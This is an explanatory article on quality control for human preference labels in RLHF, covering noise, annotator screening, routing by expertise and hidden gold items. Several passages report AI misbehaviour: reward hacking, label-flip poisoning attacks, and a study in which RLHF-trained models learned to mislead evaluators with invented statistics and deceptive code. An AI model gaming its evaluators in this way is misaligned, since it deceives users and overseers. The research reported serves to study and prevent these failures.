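# Quality control for crowdsourced preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback

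## How people's comparisons train a model, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator, a person paid to judge model outputs, reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices, trains a second model to predict them, and uses that model's scores to train the language model. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Developers ask people to compare answers because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

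The trained model inherits the flaws in annotators' choices. A project with dozens of annotators will have some who are tired or do not know the subject, and perhaps a few who click at random. A single label looks the same whoever produced it. Quality control is the work of finding out which annotators' labels to trust on which subjects.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A comparison consists of one prompt and two answers, and the annotator's recorded choice is a preference label. Interfaces differ in how much they record. Lambert recounts that in Anthropic's early RLHF work, annotators rated their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint for a tie. The developers then reduced each rating to a binary label for training, which discarded how strong the preference was. The label is also relative, so when both answers are wrong, it records which one the annotator thought was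 less bad.

The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

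If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 of 100 labels on this pair will favor A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label pushes the score difference in its own direction, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to that label. A label for A therefore raises the difference with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B lowers it with a strength of 0.73. If A is in fact the better response, the model already ranks the pair correctly, and a mistaken label has nearly three times the effect of a correct one.

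In the last stage, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Errors in the reward model are dangerous here because the language model can raise its score by exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking.

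Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same labels without a reward model. Its loss has the same Bradley-Terry form and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model's starting probabilities. A wrong label therefore affects the language model directly, and there is no separate reward model to inspect.

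### Who makes the comparisons in 2026

Many developers buy their labels from vendors. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Many of the annotators are now specialists. The Turkish news site bianet reports that brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation supply coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists, who write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. One contractor told the site that the client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the grading rubrics kept changing. This is one person's account, but under those conditions a conscientious annotator would start to guess. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*,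 cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI has thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Outsiders know little about how these companies check labels. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

Suppose 50 annotators label 200 comparisons each, producing 10,000 comparisons with one label apiece. If 40 of them pick the better answer nine times in ten and the other ten click at random, the first group contributes 800 wrong labels and the second about 1,000. Then 18% of the dataset is wrong, and more than half of the wrong labels come from a fifth of the annotators.

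### Five causes of a bad or puzzling label

Label noise means preference labels that differ from what a careful, competent judge would have given. Carelessness is its simplest cause. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who either judges a comparison carefully, so that the label follows the preferences of the population at large, or labels it at random. When a pair has an obvious answer, a random label is right half the time. An annotator who labels a fifth of such pairs at random and the rest perfectly therefore has a reliability (the probability that a label matches the answer taken as correct) of 90%.

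An annotator who works hard may still make errors from lack of knowledge. These errors cluster by subject, so a good judge of short stories may do no better than chance on tax law. A firmly held misconception is worse than ignorance because it pushes the annotator's reliability below one half.

Nearly everybody makes some of the same errors. Lambert lists known biases towards longer answers, answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's beliefs, certain formatting habits, and answers that open well. If 49 of 50 annotators favour longer answers, their agreement looks like evidence of quality.

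Annotators can also lie. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Hao and Duan model annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes deliberate flips from random annotation error because an attacker can steer a model towards a target behaviour by flipping a small, well-chosen subset of labels. This research examines what a dishonest annotator could achieve but does not establish how many there are.

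Finally, two careful people may disagree because they want different things. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In one, the user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one of the answers puts it at 2 PM, so almost everyone will reject that answer. In the other, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance, and both are appropriate. Oddly, the paper still assumes a single true preference for the practical answer in the second case and treats the opposite choice as noise. Liu and colleagues instead argue that preference annotation typically has no true label, because annotators may legitimately differ. A project that assumes every comparison has one right answer will mark annotators down for differences in taste.

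### What each tool can detect

A gold item is a comparison whose answer was fixed in advance. A duplicate item is a comparison that the same annotator sees twice. Overlap is the number of annotators who label the same comparison, and it must be at least two to check annotators against each other. Weighting sets how much each annotator's labels count, based on reliability estimates from the other tools.

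| Cause | Gold item | Duplicate item | Overlap | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Detects it | Detects it: the two labels often differ | Detects it if most others are careful | Limits the damage |
| Lack of knowledge | Detects it on items from the same subject | Only if the annotator guesses | Detects it if most others know the subject | Limits the damage if weights vary by subject |
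| Shared bias | Only if the bias favours the wrong answer | No | No: everyone agrees | No |
| Deliberate misreporting | Unless the annotator spots the item or lies only on other topics | No: a steady liar is consistent | Detects it if liars are few | Limits the damage once someone has found it |
| Real difference in preference | No, and may count it as error | Consistent labels are a hint of it | Reveals disagreement but not the reason | May silence a minority |

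Combining checks helps narrow down why an annotator's labels differ from the others'. An annotator who often disagrees with the others but makes the same choices on duplicate items is probably not careless. The remaining explanations are a misconception, deliberately false answers or a different taste. Shared bias is the hardest to find because only gold items can expose it, and only if their author avoided it.

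A mismatch on a duplicate item does not always mean the annotator was careless. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers. After four of each worker's twenty comparisons, the next page showed the rejected answer as the worker's choice. Workers failed to report the switch in 91% of these cases, and some justified the answer they had just rejected. The page did not show the other answer, which made the switch harder to spot, but the result still suggests that many choices between unfamiliar texts reflect only weak preferences. An annotator who reverses a choice on a close pair may have been paying full attention, whereas a reversal on an obvious pair is much better evidence of carelessness. Written justifications are also a weak check, because those that followed an unnoticed switch matched the genuine ones in length and timing.

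### How much noise there is

Published noise rates for human labels range from under 4% to nearly 50%, partly because studies count noise differently. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, gathered figures from earlier work, including one of 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on the benchmark MT-Bench. They call a label noisy if it disagrees with a reference such as an expert's choice. Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed only 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 training comparisons. Wu's own crowdworkers matched the published labels in 56% of cases.

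Automatic estimates vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that disagree with a trained classifier's predictions, on several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which all have human labels. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of all binary labels, so the SHP figure may mean mainly that those labels are hard to predict. All these numbers measure disagreement with some reference and don't separate the five causes.

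### What noise costs

Gao and colleagues measured in 2024 how label errors affect the trained model. They needed a known right answer for every comparison, so they used the scores of a reward model with 11 billion parameters to decide which answer was better. A smaller language model, T5-Large, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The researchers paired the answers, labelled each pair by the reward model's scores, and corrupted a set share of the labels, from 5% to 50%. They then trained T5-Large on these labels with DPO and measured its win rate, which is how often its new answers scored higher with the reward model than its answers from before DPO. They ran the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue.

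Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time. Training did harm only at 50% noise, where labels carry no information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for a 30% loss from 10% more flips, but a loss that large occurred only above 40% noise.

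Gao and colleagues also tried three kinds of noise: random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and labels from an imprecise reward model. They found that each kind did similar harm at the same rate, and concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise and not on its kind. Later experiments suggest that the kind matters too.

Xu and colleagues flipped labels based on features of each pair, such as the lengths of the answers. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO on HH_Golden, a dataset with a wide gap between chosen and rejected answers. Flipping 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping the same share lowered the win rate by only seven points. With 40% of labels flipped, the UltraFeedback win rate recovered to 64%, although the model's accuracy at telling the better answer from the worse fell from 68% to 52%.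 This suggests that a single win rate judged by another language model is an unreliable measure.

Wu flipped labels in the HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, too little to notice in a routine check. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% flips in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger. Wu interprets this as lost signal, but part of the drop follows from how the Bradley-Terry model converts preference rates into scores. If 90% of people prefer an answer and 16% of labels flip at random, 77% of the recorded labels favour that answer. The fitted score gap then falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the preferred answer still scores higher.

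The targeted flips are more worrying. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in Wu's experiment, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues didn't see this difference, probably because they randomized the labels of the closest pairs, whereas Wu reversed every one. Wu also found that a reward model trained with half the labels flipped, which makes them pure noise, still tended to give longer answers higher scores. When this model chose from up to 64 candidate answers, its picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them rose steadily with the number of candidates.

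Purely random errors do less damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the training labels were random and to 0.757 when half were. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the scaling trend still held with a slightly looser fit. The authors suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

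The recent *CleanRM* experiments tested the finished language model, although they used labels on single answers rather than comparisons. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model built on corrupted labels, and it got a safety score of 0.665 on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests. With their correction for noise, the score was 0.794. They report no such run on clean labels, so the full effect of the noise remains unknown. In all of these experiments, a program rather than people made the labeling errors.

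In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, ten random clickers brought the noise rate to 18%, within the range where Gao and colleagues found mild losses. If the same ten annotators instead always picked the longer answer, and the longer answer was worse in 40% of comparisons, they would produce 800 wrong labels instead of 1,000, and the noise rate would drop to 16%. But the dataset would then hold 2,000 labels that reward length regardless of quality. Duplicate items would not expose these annotators, because they would pick the same longer answer both times.

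## Choosing annotators and matching them to the subject

It is cheapest to deal with careless annotators before they have labelled anything. Projects usually start with the information a crowdwork platform already holds about a candidate, then give the candidate a test and a trial batch, and then measure how often the candidate agrees with the project's own staff. For specialist subjects, they may also check a degree or work history. Candidates who do well at every stage can still label badly later.

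### Platform record, test and trial batch

Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, gives a "Master" qualification to workers with a strong record. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic invited US-based workers with this qualification when it collected the comparisons in HH-RLHF. The researchers had also tried the general and international workforce and saw considerably lower quality, though they relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. A good record shows that past clients accepted someone's work, but much of that work was probably simpler than comparing two long answers. Clients who approve everything unread also improve a worker's record.

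Anthropic then looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who produced about 80% of the data. Any one of these workers' habits could affect thousands of comparisons. The researchers judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the conjecture that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter on the labels. They later found the 63% agreement between workers and researchers that Wu cites. They also noticed that workers often preferred answers containing broken links, which one click would have exposed, so the quality of a worker's conversations was evidently a poor guide to whether that worker checked answers.

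A qualification test asks candidates to read the guidelines and apply them to sample items. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series of preference datasets of that name, NVIDIA engaged about 200 US annotators through the vendor Scale AI. Candidates took a training course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Such a test removes people who misread the instructions or never opened them. Because the project needs an answer key, the test has to rely on fairly clear cases, so it reveals little about a candidate's judgement on close ones. Candidates can also get help with the test, and if some contractors use AI for the paid work, some candidates will use it here too.

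In a trial batch, the candidate labels actual comparisons in the real interface, and staff review the results before assigning more. Staff can see for the first time how fast the candidate works and whether label quality changes over the batch. But the batch covers only a few subjects, and candidates who know they are on trial may take more care than they will a month later. Only checks during the main work, such as hidden test items, can show whether they stay careful.

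Poor trial results can also be the project's fault. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate single answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The weighting penalizes large gaps between ratings much more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. The team and its vendor then clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as rating helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Reviewers looked at every annotation at least twice, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who seemed untrustworthy or consistently disagreed with the others, after which kappa rose to 0.706.

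Part of that rise comes from selection. *HelpSteer2* used up to five annotators per answer and kept only the three ratings that agreed best. If five people chose between two options by flipping coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping those three would give perfect agreement on labels that contain no information. The distortion in *HelpSteer2* is smaller because the ratings had five levels and the project added a fourth and fifth annotator only when the first three differed by more than two points. Still, the final dataset excludes about half of all annotations, and the kappa figures do not separate the effect of better guidelines from the effect of discarding ratings.

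### Agreement with the project's own staff

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening annotators: whether they agree with each other and whether they agree with experts. The experts are often the project's own researchers. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent Scale AI about 100 of their own comparisons along with the instructions. They reported that their comparisons had no clear right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder for the vendor.

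For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI made agreement with researchers a hiring criterion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four parts to the screening:

- Candidates flagged sensitive content, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement.
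- They wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing, then made the final choice subjectively. It hired about 40 contractors.

A test like this catches random clickers, who would match the researchers on only about half of two-way choices. But agreement depends on taste as well as competence. Suppose half of the screening comparisons have a clearly better answer and the other half are matters of taste. A careful candidate gets 90% of the clear ones right but has tastes unrelated to the researchers', and so matches them on half of the rest. That makes 70% overall, which fails a 75% cutoff. A sloppier candidate who gets only 75% of the clear ones right but shares the researchers'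 taste on 80% of the others scores 77.5% and passes.

Over a few hundred applicants, such a rule fills the pool with people who judge as the researchers do. Their labels will agree with each other and with any gold items the same researchers write, so later checks will not reveal the problem. The 75% cutoff was also demanding. In earlier work on summarization, which OpenAI cites, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, plus or minus four points.

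*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases. The model sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward a willingness to admit uncertainty.

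For the same project, OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and kept their labels out of the training data. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as much as the screened group did. They also agreed with each other more often (77.3% against 72.6%), so unless their comparisons were easier, screening did not make annotators more consistent. It is mildly reassuring that people the researchers had not picked still liked the model, but the comparison would not reveal tastes shared by everyone those vendors supply. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

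A project can limit the damage by scoring candidates only on comparisons where several people from outside the research team independently agree. In the example above, the careful candidate would then score higher, by 90% to 75%. Using different annotators for the training labels and the final evaluation also helps. The 2019 project did not separate them, and its researchers called this "perilous" because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

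### What a credential adds

Annotators from a general pool can be careful, honest and fluent but know nothing about programming. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States. Wang and colleagues judged that these annotators lacked expertise in code, and therefore removed prompts that contained code, along with prompts in languages other than English. This avoided uninformed labels but left code and other languages out of the dataset.

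OpenAI took a looser approach with InstructGPT, generally telling annotators to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Even so, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mentions in a footnote that annotators sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. An annotator working this way can check whether an answer addresses the question, but not whether it reads naturally or insults the reader by using the wrong form of address. A rule about skipping also depends on annotators recognizing what they do not know, and anyone whose pay depends on finished items has a reason not to skip.

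In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA recruited annotators by subject. Science and mathematics tasks required a relevant degree, code tasks required work experience in software engineering, and tasks in each of 13 languages other than English required fluency in that language. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five labelling each comparison. They could search the web but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. The final dataset holds 40,476 comparisons, a little over half of them from the three specialist pools.

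It is hard to say how much the credentials contributed. Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code, and they credit strict recruitment among other things. But the general pool, which had looser entry requirements, reached 0.896. The project calculated all these figures after keeping the three labels that agreed best and dropping comparisons with large remaining disagreement. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the previous best. But the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and had longer conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using specialists.

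The vendor that supplies annotators may matter as much as their degrees. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding comparisons, and they rated one answer "better" than the other in most cases. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual annotators, whose combined labels clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the gap. A project that compares annotators across subjects should therefore first find out whether different companies trained them.

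To measure what expertise adds, a project needs experts and non-experts to label the same comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a dataset with this design, MultiPref, in which each of 10,461 comparisons was labelled by two annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers, all from a pool of 227 people. Researchers can then check whether two experts agree with each other more often than an expert agrees with a crowdworker. If they do, the degree makes a difference, but the difference could be knowledge or merely a taste acquired in graduate school. Telling which requires comparisons with a verifiable answer.

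MultiPref's official labels are the majority vote of two experts and two crowdworkers. When both experts pick one answer and both crowdworkers pick the other, the vote is tied. *ResponseRank* ignores tied preferences in training and evaluation, as many users of such data would. A project that pays for experts and then counts votes this way loses the experts' judgement in the cases where it differs most from the crowdworkers'.

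| Project | Annotators | How the project chose them | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Agreement with researchers, writing test, self-assessment | One for most comparisons |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 20 supplied 80% of the data | MTurk record, spot checks of conversations | One, within the worker's own chat |
| HelpSteer (2023) | About 200 | Training course, preliminary assignments | One |
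| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 | Screening derived from the first HelpSteer | Three to five |
| MultiPref | 227 | Graduate degree for half of the labels | Four |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 | Degree, work experience or language, by subject | Three to five |

Specialists need the same trial batch as everyone else, with comparisons from the field they will work in. A degree or job title shows that someone once learned a subject, but not that they are paying attention. It is also often too broad. A biologist who studies bird migration, for example, may know little about drug interactions.

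### Deciding whom to ask

Once a pool contains several kinds of specialist, someone has to decide who sees which comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) call this the expertise problem, in a paper of that name. They add one quantity, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

The scores r_A and r_B now stand for the true quality of the two answers, and β measures how well the annotator can tell them apart. If A is better by one point, an annotator with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time. A β of 1 gives 73%, a β of 0.2 gives 55%, and a β of 0 gives 50%. In the paper, β depends on both the annotator and the comparison. Each annotator's β is highest in their specialty and falls as comparisons move away from it.

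Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated annotators with different specialties compared short stretches of movement. One version of the program sent each comparison to a random annotator, and the other sent it to the annotator with the highest β. Choosing by β raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 on the walking task and from 396 to 756 on the pole task. The pole result is weak because individual runs varied by more than 300 points around the averages on that task, and each condition had five runs.

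Some comparisons fell outside everyone's specialty. The researchers tried to avoid these by pairing similar movements, which raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, perhaps because the program learns little from near-identical movements. A mixed rule that also favoured pairs where the reward model's predictions were uncertain did well on both tasks. Language model projects have less freedom to choose comparisons because their prompts come from users. A question about the tax treatment of software licences requires an annotator who knows both fields, and the pool may not include one.

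The larger obstacle is that the program in these experiments was given every annotator's β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out nobody has for real people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used degrees and job histories as a stand-in and sorted prompts into broad categories, which is a crude form of routing. Even crude routing can improve accuracy. Suppose half the annotators are programmers and half are lawyers, and each group is right 90% of the time in its own field and 60% in the other. Random assignment gives 75% correct labels. Sending every comparison to the right group gives 90%, and sending one in five to the wrong group still gives 84%.

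Other researchers have asked which annotator's answer would teach the model most. They call annotators teachers and the problem active teacher selection. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes the project knows each teacher's error rates in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes the price of each answer and lets the program decide when to ask a teacher.

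A less accurate annotator can be more informative than a very accurate one. Suppose one kind of answer is worth 5 points and the program has to determine whether another kind is worth 6 or 8. An annotator with a β of 50 will almost always prefer the second kind in either case, so the choices show only which kind is better, not by how much. An annotator with a β of 0.5 will prefer the second kind 62% of the time if it is worth 6 and 82% of the time if it is worth 8, so the program can distinguish the two cases after enough answers. This only works if the annotator makes more mistakes on closer pairs, as the formula predicts. An annotator who clicks at random on one item in five does not provide this information.

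Freedman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender that learns from three professors which conference's papers a student should read. Over 500 runs of 1,000 steps each, the program that chose when and whom to ask earned more reward than programs that asked on a fixed schedule. It also clearly beat a version of itself that asked a random professor each time. However, the fixed-schedule programs were a weak comparison because they always asked the professor with a β of 0.01, who picks the better of two papers only 52% of the time even when the papers differ by seven points.

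The method also assumes that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it, so it cannot represent honest differences in taste. It still needs a β for each teacher. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Czempin and colleagues that learns expertise from the labels while training the reward model. But this work assumes that nobody misleads on purpose, and it uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose the final version.

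### When the wrong answer is the convincing one

Routing relies on a suitable person noticing the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, selected one of two answers to a question about it and generated an argument for that answer. In the second, a model generated a program to solve a problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

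The researchers trained the models further with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because human evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

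For the reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators, all native English speakers with relevant experience. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and could run their own tests. All the evaluators did warm-up examples, and the researchers checked their error rates and paid them more for correct judgements. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program.

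| Task and training reward | Evaluator error, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators chose between two answers and ended up less accurate than random guessing. After training, the reading model produced authoritative-looking but made-up statistics and consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

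Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in evaluators' errors. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' output as on the earlier output, and slightly more on programs. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors, depending on the setting, so the rise did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded a model for correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself.

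This evidence is indirect for preference labels because the evaluators judged one output at a time, and seeing a correct answer next to a wrong one might have made the error easier to spot. The study also did not compare more and less capable evaluators, so it does not show how much a stricter entrance test would have helped. The time limit probably caused much of the harm on the reading task, since three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and the people who produced the answer key had no time limit.

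More annotators of the same kind would not have solved the problem. With an error rate of 58.5%, each evaluator is right 41.5% of the time, and the majority of three evaluators voting independently is right only 37% of the time. Giving annotators more time or a source to check against addresses the cause more directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* encouraged its annotators to search the web, which would expose an invented statistic if they looked it up.

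## Writing hidden test items

Entrance tests and trial batches end before the main work begins. To keep checking annotators during that work, a project mixes gold items, whose answers it has already decided, into the ordinary comparisons. A gold item that annotators cannot tell from the rest is called a honeypot. An attention check openly tells the annotator which answer to choose, or asks about something obvious, so it tests only whether the annotator is reading.

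### Gold items in search and image labelling

Gold items come from older kinds of crowdwork, in which right answers were easier to find. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, had MTurk workers label an online shop's search results as matching, not matching, off topic or spam. A phone case returned for the query "iphone" counts as not matching. Experts at the shop had already judged the gold items. Each worker had to complete 20 of these successfully before starting, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary results. Workers who got a gold item wrong saw the right answer with an explanation, and the system blocked those who made too many mistakes.

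One experiment tested whether the mix of right answers among the gold items affected the workers. In the test data, 83% of results were "not matching". When the gold had a similarly lopsided mix, the workers' majority vote was 85% accurate, barely better than answering "not matching" every time. When "matching" and "not matching" each made up a little under half of the gold, the vote was 87.67% accurate. Individual workers were more accurate with the lopsided gold (79% against 75%), because guessing the most common answer is usually correct. Only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each condition, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

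In preference labelling, annotators could form the same habit around any feature that the right gold answers share. If the right answer is usually the longer one, or the one that refuses a request, annotators who learn their results will start to pick long answers or refusals. A gold set should therefore show the right answer equally often on each side of the screen and include plenty of items in which the longer answer is worse.

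Writing gold items by hand is slow. Oleson and colleagues proposed generating them with software in 2011, as described in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The software alters data that people have already labelled, and human auditors decide which alterations to use.

In image labelling, a program can also accept answers that are nearly right. When an annotator draws a box around an object, the annotation tool Potato divides the area that box shares with the gold box by the total area the two cover. According to the tool's documentation, *Quality Control Features*, it accepts the answer by default if the result is at least 0.5 and the label is right. Gold can also help when workers are shown it openly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that the accuracy of such boxes was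 then 7% above the baseline.

### Why most comparisons cannot serve as gold

A reviewer can check whether a box around a car is in roughly the right place, but preference data often has no true labels, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples from the HelpSteer dataset, the prompt asks for the history of the bed, and both answers run from simple platforms and mats to canopy beds and adjustable ones. If a project made this a gold item, an annotator who read both answers carefully would be little more likely to pass than one who flipped a coin.

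Ambiguous pairs are common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large-scale project to collect preference data, found many that were extremely ambiguous. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both answers were requests for clarification in slightly different words. The project prioritized objective pairs that left little room for controversy and discarded pairs when annotators could not decide which answer was better.

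People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks a given answer with probability 0.8 each time would repeat the choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If that describes these participants, each would get one item in five wrong even with an answer key written for them alone. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one answer "much better".

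### Certain answers in an ordinary format

Liu and colleagues propose two criteria for gold items: a highly certain answer, and the same format as the ordinary items.

The need for certainty follows from the model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, in which an annotator either judges a comparison carefully or labels it at random. Let θ be the share of comparisons that the annotator judges carefully, and p the share of careful people who prefer answer A. The probability that the annotator picks A is

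$$P(\text{label } A) = \theta p + (1-\theta)\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \theta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If p is 0.5, everyone picks A half the time, whatever their θ, so the label can't be used to measure care. If p is 0.95, an annotator who is always careful picks A 95% of the time, one who is careful half the time picks it 72.5% of the time, and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. If p is 0.7, the same three pick A 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, so they are much harder to tell apart. To estimate a θ of about 0.5 with the same precision, a project would need roughly six items with a p of 0.7 for each item with a p of 0.95.

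The format matters because an annotator who can spot the gold items can save effort by being careful only on those. The results on the gold items would then not show how careful the annotator was on the thousands of other comparisons.

These criteria are hard to meet together. Many comparisons are close, so an item on which nearly everyone agrees is unusual even if it comes from the same dataset and has the same layout as the others.

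Attention checks that openly tell annotators which answer to give have a certain answer, but they do not look like ordinary items and require no judgement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a project in which annotators read German TikTok comments and marked hostility towards immigrants. One candidate passed the instructed checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators, little better than chance, on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers caught the problem only because they also measured agreement. The six annotators they kept all scored 100% on the checks during the main round, so the checks could not be used to tell which of them was better.

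A check that asks for a fact about the two texts can be less obvious and still have a definite answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators compared chatbot answers that contained advertisements, and one check asked which answer had the advertisement earlier. An annotator who gets this right has probably looked at both answers, but may still be a poor judge of which is better.

### Where the right answer comes from

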